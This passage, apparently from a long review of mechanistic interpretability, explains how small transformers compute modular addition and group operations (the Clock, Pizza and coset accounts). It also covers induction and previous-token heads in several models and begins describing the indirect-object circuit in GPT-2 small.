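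The activations are consistent with the weights. When the researchers projected the MLP activations onto the ten directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each projection. The sum can therefore be read along these directions but not from any single neuron, although the neurons do specialise. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

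The account of step 2 is less complete. In two of the heads, one for k = 35 and one for k = 52, the attention weight varies as a wave at that frequency and multiplies information at the same frequency, which produces the products that the identities need. The other two heads seem only to strengthen the embeddings. By elimination, the products for the remaining three frequencies must come from the MLP. The quadratic formulas describe the outputs of its neurons but don't explain how sums and a ReLU approximate multiplication.

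Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. These results show what the logits consist of, but not where the network computes them. Interventions on the MLP are more informative about that. Keeping only the ten directions in its activations halved the loss, while deleting those ten and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the quadratic formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

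They also used the account to follow the network through training. At each stage, they deleted the five frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, this loss rose steadily while ordinary training and test loss barely moved. The network was coming to rely on the five frequencies long before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, which happened as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. If the account fitted only the finished weights, there would be no reason to expect it to pick out anything useful halfway through training.

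Four more networks that differed only in their seed used different sets of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the frequencies a network used always made it worse than chance. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the amount of data and the number of layers, and concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some variation of the algorithm. The variations were wide, and in one of these networks the sum of cosines explains only 63.9% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had embeddings that were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

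### Testing the steps together

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this evidence examines the steps of the algorithm one at a time. An error that is harmless in one step can still spoil the next. They propose four axioms that an interpretation should satisfy. The researcher cuts the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. At each cut, a function α translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and a function γ translates them back. The following must then hold for a share of at least 1 − ε of inputs:

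- Prefix equivalence: when both run from the input to the same cut, the translated activations equal the algorithm's variables.
- Component equivalence: the same is true of a single step, if the algorithm starts from the network's own translated activations.
- Prefix replaceability: if the algorithm does everything up to a cut and the network finishes the job, the network's output stays the same.
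- Component replaceability: the output also stays the same if the algorithm replaces only one step.

In symbols, prefix equivalence at cut i says

Pr[αᵢ(network up to i, on x) = algorithm up to i, on α₀(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

A smaller ε is better, and Palumbo and colleagues report a cautious upper estimate of it. By their reading, Nanda and colleagues had evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms.

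They divided the addition network into three parts: the embedding, the attention heads with the input side of the MLP, and everything after that. They restricted α and γ to linear maps and fitted them on the training pairs. This gave an ε of 0.000335, which corresponds to no failures on roughly 8,900 held-out pairs.

That result depends on what "equal" means for variables that can take any value. At the second cut, Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the remaining steps of both the network and the algorithm. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε was 1, so no input passed. Rounding is a strict test because ten numbers (a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies) must all match, and failing it does not refute the account. However, the failure makes the near-perfect score weaker evidence about the middle of the computation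 than about the answer, a trade-off that Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge.

Their second case is a two-layer transformer that they trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part conditions, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". Each formula had ten conditions and up to five variables, and the network was right 99.76% of the time. According to their interpretation, the first layer gathers the two halves of each condition in one place. The second layer has 512 neurons, of which only 34 matter. These neurons check the formula against particular choices from the 32 possible choices of values, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active enough.

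They tried two descriptions of those 34 neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active when at least one assignment of true and false values from a short list satisfies the formula. The other allows exceptions. For example, it describes neuron 36 as active if setting x₀ and x₁ to true and the rest to false satisfies the formula, unless setting x₁ and x₃ to true and the rest to false also satisfies it.

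| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the network's output when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| With exceptions | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The description that predicts the network's internal state less accurately preserves its output better, so anyone who tested only outputs would have chosen it. The low figures in the last column also depend on γ, which sets each active neuron to 2 even though any activation above 0.5 counts as active. Without this boost, substitution changes the output for 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9% with the exceptions.

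Palumbo and colleagues also checked whether the prefix axioms detect errors that the component axioms miss. They corrupted the first step of their own interpretation by replacing 1% of the conditions at random. The component scores for the later steps did not change, but the prefix error at the output rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other had constant attention, so its heads passed on both inputs with fixed weights and could not multiply them. Both kinds learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition for this circular arrangement, which it calls a robust regularity.

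The two networks differ in their next step. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the difference as adding angles versus adding vectors. The Clock adds angles, which requires multiplication. In the network with constant attention, Zhong and colleagues found an algorithm that averages the two points on the circle and works from the midpoint. They named it the Pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle and the algorithm has to work out which slice each one falls in.

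This works because every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on one line through the centre, so the line is enough to identify the answer. In the example with a modulus of 7, 3 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint is 0.22 from the centre at an angle of about 231 degrees. The midpoint of 4 and 5, which have the same sum, is at the same angle but 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is on the same line, on the opposite side of the centre. A network with a ReLU can compute absolute values, which lets it treat the two halves of the line alike.

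At a single frequency, the two algorithms give each candidate answer these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

For the correct c, the last factor is 1. The Clock's score is then the same for every pair, while the Pizza's score depends on how far apart a and b are, and is 0.22 for 3 and 6 but 0.90 for 4 and 5. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They take the spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, average it over all differences, and divide by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for almost all the variation in the correct logit, as in the Pizza. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard transformer 0.85.

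Another test compares the effects of making the same small change to the embedding of a and to the embedding of b. The effects should be the same if the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, but under the Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on the value of b. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard one.

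Removing some of the circles from the embeddings shows the difference between the two networks most clearly. With one circle left, the Pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. At those differences, a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre whatever the answer is. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard transformer reached 100% with three, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b. Using several frequencies therefore has an additional benefit in the Pizza network, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

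Zhong and colleagues could switch a network from one algorithm to the other by varying its width or the strength of its attention, and the change was abrupt. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did not use circles.

These results make some of the earlier evidence less decisive. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares networks trained under different learning rules, reports that the Clock's cosines explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits that follow the Pizza formula exactly. We would therefore expect 81% from a network that does not use the Clock, and some of the variations that Nanda and colleagues trained score close to that or lower. The lenient version of the axioms may have the same weakness. The Pizza's vector differs from the Clock's only in being shorter, so it would usually lead to the same answer, and the Clock account would probably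 satisfy these axioms on a Pizza network too.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* uses a sharper check, measuring how much the Pizza formula adds to the share of variance explained once the cosines are already in the model. The formula adds 0.19 for the artificial Pizza and at most 0.0012 for the networks in that study, which learned addition modulo 31. These networks have a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, so they look even more like the Clock than the original Clock network does.

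A network can have high distance irrelevance without multiplying. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a network in which each hidden neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with random shifts, and applies a ReLU. With suitable output weights, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The neurons only add, as in the Pizza, but the random shifts average out any dependence on a − b, so the total score behaves like the Clock's. Such a network could therefore be classified as a Pizza based on its single neurons or as a Clock based on their sum.

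### Multiplying permutations

The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, which means that the operation is associative and has an identity and inverses. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where the operation is to do one rearrangement after another and the order matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the rotation account to groups in general. Mathematicians can represent each element a of a group as a matrix ρ(a), and these matrices multiply as the elements do, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network embeds a and b as such matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). For addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the method reduces to the Clock.

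Most groups have several such representations, and which ones a network uses varies with the seed, as the frequencies do. The account fits some groups better than others. It explains 95% to 98% of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113, but 46%, 51% and 68% for three networks that learned the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, and 59% for one that learned the rearrangements of five objects. All of these networks had a tiny test error, so the unexplained variance is not simply due to a failure to learn the task.

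*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offers a rival account of networks that learned to combine rearrangements. Suppose five people change seats. The rearrangements that leave the fifth person in place form a subgroup, and sorting all 120 rearrangements by where that person ends up gives five sets of 24, called cosets. Now suppose rearrangement a is followed by rearrangement b. If a moves the fifth person to the second seat, and b moves whoever is in the second seat to the fourth, then the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset that puts the fifth person in the fourth seat. In this account, a few coarse facts like this are enough to identify the combined rearrangement without multiplying matrices.

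The dispute is hard to settle from the weights because both accounts predict weights concentrated on the same representation. Any function that depends only on where the fifth person ends up is a constant plus a term from what mathematicians call the standard representation. The network with the 59% figure used that representation and one other. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would need to intervene on intermediate values and find a case where multiplying matrices and intersecting cosets lead to different outputs. The same problem arises in small networks that compute logic functions, where researchers can count the competing explanations.

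### One template for many networks

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that cosets also reconcile the Clock with the Pizza. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 35 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it is one of 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28 and 33. If it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, it is one of 2, 9, 16, 23 and 30. Only 23 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, and intersecting a few cosets is enough to find the answer.

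Because 113 is prime, it has no useful cosets of this kind, so the proposal is that neurons use approximate ones. The frequency k = 14 gives scores close to 1 to answers that are off by 8 or 16, so it approximately tests whether an answer differs from the correct one by a multiple of 8. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and adding the scores favors answers that share a group with the correct one at every frequency. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which is consistent with the small number of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that approximate cosets describe the neurons well in all the architectures it tested.

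Calling two networks the same at this level does not contradict Zhong and colleagues, who call them different at a more detailed one. Each level supports its own predictions:

| Description | Which networks share it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Waves at k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | One trained network | Which frequencies it cannot do without |
| The Clock, adding angles | Zhong and colleagues' standard transformer, but not the one with constant attention | With few circles left, accuracy does not depend on a − b |
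| Intersection of approximate cosets | All architectures tested in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* | A few frequencies will suffice, whichever they are |
| Correct addition modulo 113 | Every successful network, and a look-up table | Nothing about the inside |

A type identity claim is thus false in the first row, holds at most for a restricted class of architectures in the second, and has good support in the third. The description in the third row is still informative because it excludes some possibilities, such as a look-up table. But it can't be used to predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong, because the Clock and the Pizza fail on different pairs.

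Part of the template may extend to large language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The mechanism consists of several circles, as in the small transformers, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of them is a circle of twelve months, which the analogy with the network trained on a modulus of 113 might have led a researcher to look for.

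## Attention heads that look back at earlier tokens

Unlike the networks trained only on addition modulo 113, a general language model has to continue almost any text, and detecting when part of the text has occurred before helps it do so. If a story has already mentioned "Anna Lind" and the latest word is "Anna", the next word is quite likely to be "Lind". Researchers have tied the concept "the token that followed this one last time" to a pair of attention heads in different layers. Similar heads appear in many models, so they are useful for testing whether a mechanism recurs.

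### Two heads that complete a pattern

Suppose an attention head is processing the last word of "Anna Lind said that Anna", where each word is one token. The head computes a vector called a query at that position and a vector called a key at every position it can read from. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds the products to get a score for each position. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which set how much the head reads from each position, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Separate learned weights determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

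The two heads complete the pattern as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Lind", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Anna".
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query from the last token, "Anna", and compares it with keys that contain the information from step 1. The key at "Lind" matches.
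3. The induction head copies the token at that position to the end of the text, which raises the logit of "Lind" as the next token.

If the matching key scores 5 and the other four score 0, the match receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the attention:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Anna | Lind | said | that | Anna |
| Information from the previous-token head | none | follows "Anna" | follows "Lind" | follows "said" | follows "that" |
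| Induction head's attention from position 5 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The induction head depends on the previous-token head. A head computes each attention score from the vectors at two positions, and the vector at "Lind" contains no information about "Anna" until the previous-token head copies it there. A standard transformer with one layer therefore cannot have an induction head.

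Models that add position information to the residual stream can produce the same behaviour in another way. One head can attend from the last "Anna" to the first and copy that token's position, and a later head can then attend to the next position. In both versions, the final head attends to "Lind" and copies it, so its attention weights alone would not show which algorithm the model uses.

### What the weights of small models show

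*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head cannot be relying on memorised common word pairs.

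The Anthropic group had first found induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. These models were small enough that the group could check the algorithm against the weights. For each head, they multiplied the relevant weight matrices to get a table of how attending to any token changes the logit of every token. A head that copies should mostly raise the logit of the token it attends to. They summarised this with the table's eigenvalues, which are mostly positive for a copying head and about equally often positive and negative for a random table. They did the same for the table that matches the current token with the token before each earlier position. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables.

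The group warned that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying in every sense. They later corrected one of their measurements, which showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit in that model is larger than the two-step version. The evidence for identifying the mechanism in small models is still strong, because the account makes separate predictions about the weights and about behaviour on random text, and both were right.

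### How much of in-context learning the heads explain

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start.

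Induction heads formed in the same period, and neither change happened in one-layer models. The timing alone is weak evidence, partly because nearly all the models read the same training text in the same order. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. In the altered models, each head learns a number α that mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

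The key at "Lind" can then contain "Anna" without relying on an earlier head. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models might show it sooner, and both predictions held.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, while removing most other heads increased it. The model can often predict a token either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text, so damage to the first method leaves more room for the second to improve the prediction.

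The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues consider their ablations only suggestive evidence about the main source of in-context learning in small models with MLP blocks, and they did no ablations on their full-scale models. For those, they relied mainly on correlations and on examples from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. One head in that model, which passes the test on random tokens, also attends to the corresponding words when a text appears in English, French and German. Another head matched lines by type in an artificial text. On a line with a month and an animal, it attended to earlier lines with a month and an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on the correct places.

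Researchers still dispute how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. Trott cites two 2025 studies in this debate, by Yin and Steinhardt and by Feucht and colleagues. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise Yin and Steinhardt's study as finding that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. They also cite earlier work in which in-context learning was limited to an early stage of training.

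These findings are compatible with much of what Olsson and colleagues reported. They wrote that their case is stronger for when in-context learning first appears than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the score stays at 0.4. Their score also covers every way in which earlier text helps, from repeated names to the topic of a document. Learning a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt is a narrower ability, and induction heads could account for most of the score without accounting for most of this ability.

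The answer also depends on what counts as induction. The translation head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. If "induction" includes finding anything similar earlier in the text and continuing by analogy, it is easier to claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but fewer results would contradict that claim. The original definition predicts how a head will behave on random tokens, which can be tested, and the direct causal evidence supports the claim under that definition.

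### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott's experiment tests whether the first half of the circuit recurs. It covers nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models that researchers released together with checkpoints (copies saved during training). The sizes have 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which gives 36 models. Trott ran them on ten English stories at 16 points in training and measured how much each head h attends to the preceding token, which he calls 1-back attention. For a sentence of n tokens, the score is

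R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it. In a sentence of four tokens, a head that gives the preceding token weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 has a score of 0.8. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it.

Trott then tracked the highest score of any head in each model through training. In all four model sizes, it stayed low at first and rose at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

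Any two curves that start near zero, rise once and stay up will be strongly correlated if they rise at about the same time, which makes correlations this high less surprising. Most of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and around the rise each has about twice the step count of the one before, so the experiment shows that the timing is similar but doesn't measure it very precisely. The agreement is still informative, because the definition of 1-back attention doesn't require it to appear at the same stage in models of such different sizes.

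In the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, these heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but Trott describes the agreement in position as relatively low.

This evidence shows only where heads attend, and a head could attend to the preceding token without copying anything useful from it. Trott did not test how removing one of these heads affects a model's predictions, and acknowledges this as a key limitation. Trott also did not check whether an induction head reads from any of them. The previous-token heads appeared shortly before the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, as one would expect if induction heads need them, but the two studies used different models and training data.

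### Matching every head across retrainings

Trott looked for one kind of head, but Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked of every head whether retraining the model produces another like it. They trained small transformers in 26 configurations, which varied in depth, heads per layer, training procedure and whether the model had MLP blocks. They trained the two 12-layer configurations five times each and the other 24 configurations 50 times each, using different seeds, for a total of 1,210 models.

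To compare a head with a head in another model, they ran both on 100 short prompts. For each prompt, they listed all of a head's attention weights as one long vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. They averaged this over the prompts. A head's stability is then the similarity to its best match in the same layer of another model, averaged over all the other models:

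S(h) = averageₙ [ maxₕ′ similarity(h, h′) ], where h′ ranges over the heads in the same layer of model n

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was close to 1 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability dipped similarly in other configurations, and the dip was larger in models with more layers. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was near the middle.

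A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur, and it is hard to say what score unrelated heads would get. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there. On a prompt of three tokens, a head that always attends to the preceding token and one that always attends to the current token therefore have a similarity of 1/3. Induction heads also usually attend to the first token of a text when there is no repetition. Two heads with different functions will look alike on any prompt where both do this. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer.

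The high scores in early layers could also be partly due to redundancy. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle layers are the most distinct from one another. The method allows several heads in one model to have the same best match in another, so a head in a layer full of similar heads is easier to match than a distinctive head, for which only one counterpart does the same thing.

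A head that is in layer 3 with one seed and layer 4 with another, as in the smallest Pythia, would count as unstable in this comparison even if it did the same job. Bali and colleagues repeated the comparison with heads from all layers as candidates. Scores rose only slightly and the pattern remained similar, so differences in layer explain little of the dip. For most heads, the best match was in the same layer of the other model, with more exceptions in the middle layers.

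They also report that unstable heads in deeper layers matter more than stable heads in the same layers, which would make it harder to find the most important mechanisms in every model. They removed each head in turn, measured how much the model's predictions got worse, and correlated the damage with the head's stability. But the correlations are small, and they describe them as somewhat noisy. Each correlation is computed from the 8, 12 or 16 heads of a single layer. The result is worth following up but too weak to support much by itself.

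The effect of weight decay is clearer. Bali and colleagues trained half of their configurations with Adam, a standard procedure for updating weights, and half with AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW made the heads clearly more stable in the models with 8 or 12 layers and in all the models without MLP blocks, and prediction quality hardly changed. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights contribute to instability. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, the layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Weight decay also helped Zhou and Klindt's small simulated networks settle on one variable per neuron. How often a mechanism recurs therefore depends partly on training settings, and researchers who claim universality should state which settings they mean.

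Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the stream's stability with CKA, which measures whether inputs represented similarly in one model are also represented similarly in another. CKA ignores rotations, so two models can score highly even if they store the same information along different directions. The comparison with heads is loose because CKA scores and cosine similarities are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the heads in two models can divide the work differently and end up with similar information in the stream. This would favour a type identity claim about what the stream contains over one about which heads put it there.

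### A head that seemed to resolve ambiguity

"Lamb" means an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the heads that help Pythia models tell such meanings apart. They used 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated how closely related the two uses of a noun are. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun. These distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the model with 14 million parameters and 52% for the one with 410 million.

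In the smaller model, two heads in layer 3 attended from the noun to the word before it, and their attention to that word increased as the distances came to track the ratings better. One of them, head 2, gave that word 76% of its attention on average. Head 2 may help disambiguate the noun, or it may simply attend to the preceding token. These sentences can't distinguish the two, because the word that settles the meaning always comes immediately before the noun.

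Rivière and Trott distinguished between the two explanations by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 then attended mainly to "of", while head 1 still attended to "friendly". When a verb settled the meaning instead, as in "He swung the bat", other heads attended to it, mostly in layer 6. "Previous-token head" therefore describes head 2 better, although it attended somewhat more to the words that settle a noun's meaning than to preceding tokens in general. Some heads in the larger model passed both tests, so "disambiguation head" may be a reasonable label for those.

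Ablation gave almost the opposite ranking. The model with the heads whose attention best fits the concept depends on them least. In the smaller model, Rivière and Trott disabled heads 1 and 2 by zeroing the weights that determine where they attend. On average over training, the model lost about 21 percentage points more of its original score than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. Disabling six of the most promising heads in the larger model had an effect about 30 times smaller, and no effect in the layer that best matched the human ratings. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads overlap in function.

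They also repeated the search in nine seeds of the smaller model. All nine improved at similar points in training, and their attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the word before the noun was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The ablations covered only the main release, so the evidence that these heads affect the model's representation of the noun comes from one 14-million-parameter model. The evidence that the heads recur across seeds is limited to their attention patterns.

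### Induction without attention heads

The altered models of Olsson and colleagues show that induction does not require two heads. With mixed keys, one layer is enough, and no head has to copy information from the preceding token. These models still use attention to find the match, but recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba, in their pure form, have no attention heads. They read a text one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size, so when the second "Anna" arrives, they can no longer access the vector for "Lind".

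A network without attention could still predict "Lind" after a second "Anna", but it would have to store the fact that "Lind" followed "Anna" in its state, before knowing whether "Anna" would appear again, and retrieve it later. Only half of the test on repeated random tokens would apply to such a network. Researchers could measure whether it predicts the second copy better than the first, but not prefix matching, which is defined by attention weights.

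An interchange intervention would show whether the model works this way. Suppose the model reads "Anna Lind met Carl Holm" in one run and "Anna Berg met Carl Holm" in another. The researcher would copy only the part of the state that supposedly links "Anna" to her surname from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the model should now continue "Anna" with "Berg" and still continue "Carl" with "Holm". Copying the whole state would prove nothing, for the same reason that patching the whole residual stream proves nothing.

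If both kinds of model passed such tests, we could describe both as linking each token to the one before it, then using the current token to look up what came next. In Trott's terms, they would match in function and perhaps in the relation between the two steps, but they could not match in position or in the configuration of attention weights. The shared description would also leave out a difference in behaviour. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every earlier token within its input limit, while a recurrent model's fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of pairs, so a long list of names should cause more errors in the recurrent model.

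Similar behavior across architectures is not enough to show this kind of match. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and recurrent RWKV models. As Biderman and colleagues describe the result, the predictions of all these models first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. The models learn similar things in a similar order, but quite different mechanisms could produce that similarity.

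### Following a mechanism through training

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research should explain why a model developed a behaviour as well as how the finished model produces it. They note that most work on circuits studies one model at one checkpoint. They object to claims such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" because the neurons involved can change between training runs or checkpoints. They think a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs and checkpoints. For the heads in this section, that would mean specifying the function, the timing and the relation between the two heads, but not the layer number.

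A researcher who studies only a finished network can match neurons to concepts correctly and still misjudge how important those neurons are. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, which made them seem like a promising place to start. Later work found that encouraging such neurons made networks perform worse, and that they are left over from an early stage of training.

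Biderman and colleagues call induction heads a success story for this approach because researchers have traced their link to in-context learning through training and across different settings. They also say that later results complicated the link, and both statements seem right. Checks made over the course of training are most useful for claims about many models. A researcher can test whether one deployed model relies on a particular head by removing it, without knowing when it formed.

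Timing is also limited as evidence because many things change at once. In the Pythia models, previous-token attention, the ability to separate word meanings, and the preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" all improve sharply at around 1,000 to 2,000 steps, so each would correlate with the others. Changing when a mechanism forms is a better test than observing it. Olsson and colleagues did this by mixing the keys. Biderman and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, who noticed that attention patterns reflecting syntax appear suddenly in training, shortly before a jump in grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues changed when those patterns appeared and confirmed that the patterns cause the jump.

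## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". An induction head would not help here, because the word after the earlier "to" is "the". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model finds the name. The concept is "the name that was not repeated", which in sentences of this form is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The proposed circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It has many more details to check than the two-step induction circuit, and researchers are still checking them.

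Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over sentences of this kind, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

### From the repeated name to the other one

Researchers write 9.6 for head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. In the example, the circuit works as follows:

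1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John". They add to the residual stream the information that this name has occurred before.
2. A second route produces the same kind of signal. At "went", previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", induction heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 then attend to "went". Later heads use their output as a sign that "John" is a repeat.
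3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal from there. The S stands for the subject of the second clause, which is John.
4. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) compute their queries from the stream at "to". Because of the signal, these queries match "John" poorly, so the heads attend mostly to "Mary". They copy that name, which raises its logit.

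The other two classes also act at "to". Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Eight backup name movers contribute little unless the ordinary ones are disabled.

The model therefore reaches "Mary" by elimination, and no step in this account marks Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the identity of the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. They altered prompts so that the heads carried the right value of one and the wrong value of the other. Both mattered, but position mattered more, so the name movers mostly avoid a position in the sentence and only partly avoid the word "John".

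They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Path patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another, but only along one route, such as the route straight to the logits or the route into the name movers' queries. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed the vectors of names through each head's weights and then to the logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

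If the model relies on repetition, it should make more mistakes when a sentence repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested such prompts and found many more mistakes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report that GPT-2 small's accuracy fell similarly, from 98.8% to 68.4%, when an extra clause about Mary talking on the phone came before John gives the drink. A human reader would still answer "Mary". This is the sort of specific failure that Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires, and it shows that "the name that was not repeated" describes what the circuit tracks better than "the indirect object" does.

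### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that a circuit should pass. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally, and M is the whole model. They disabled the remaining heads by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name repeats, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". They left the MLP blocks in place. In the formulas, K is a set of heads within the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without them.

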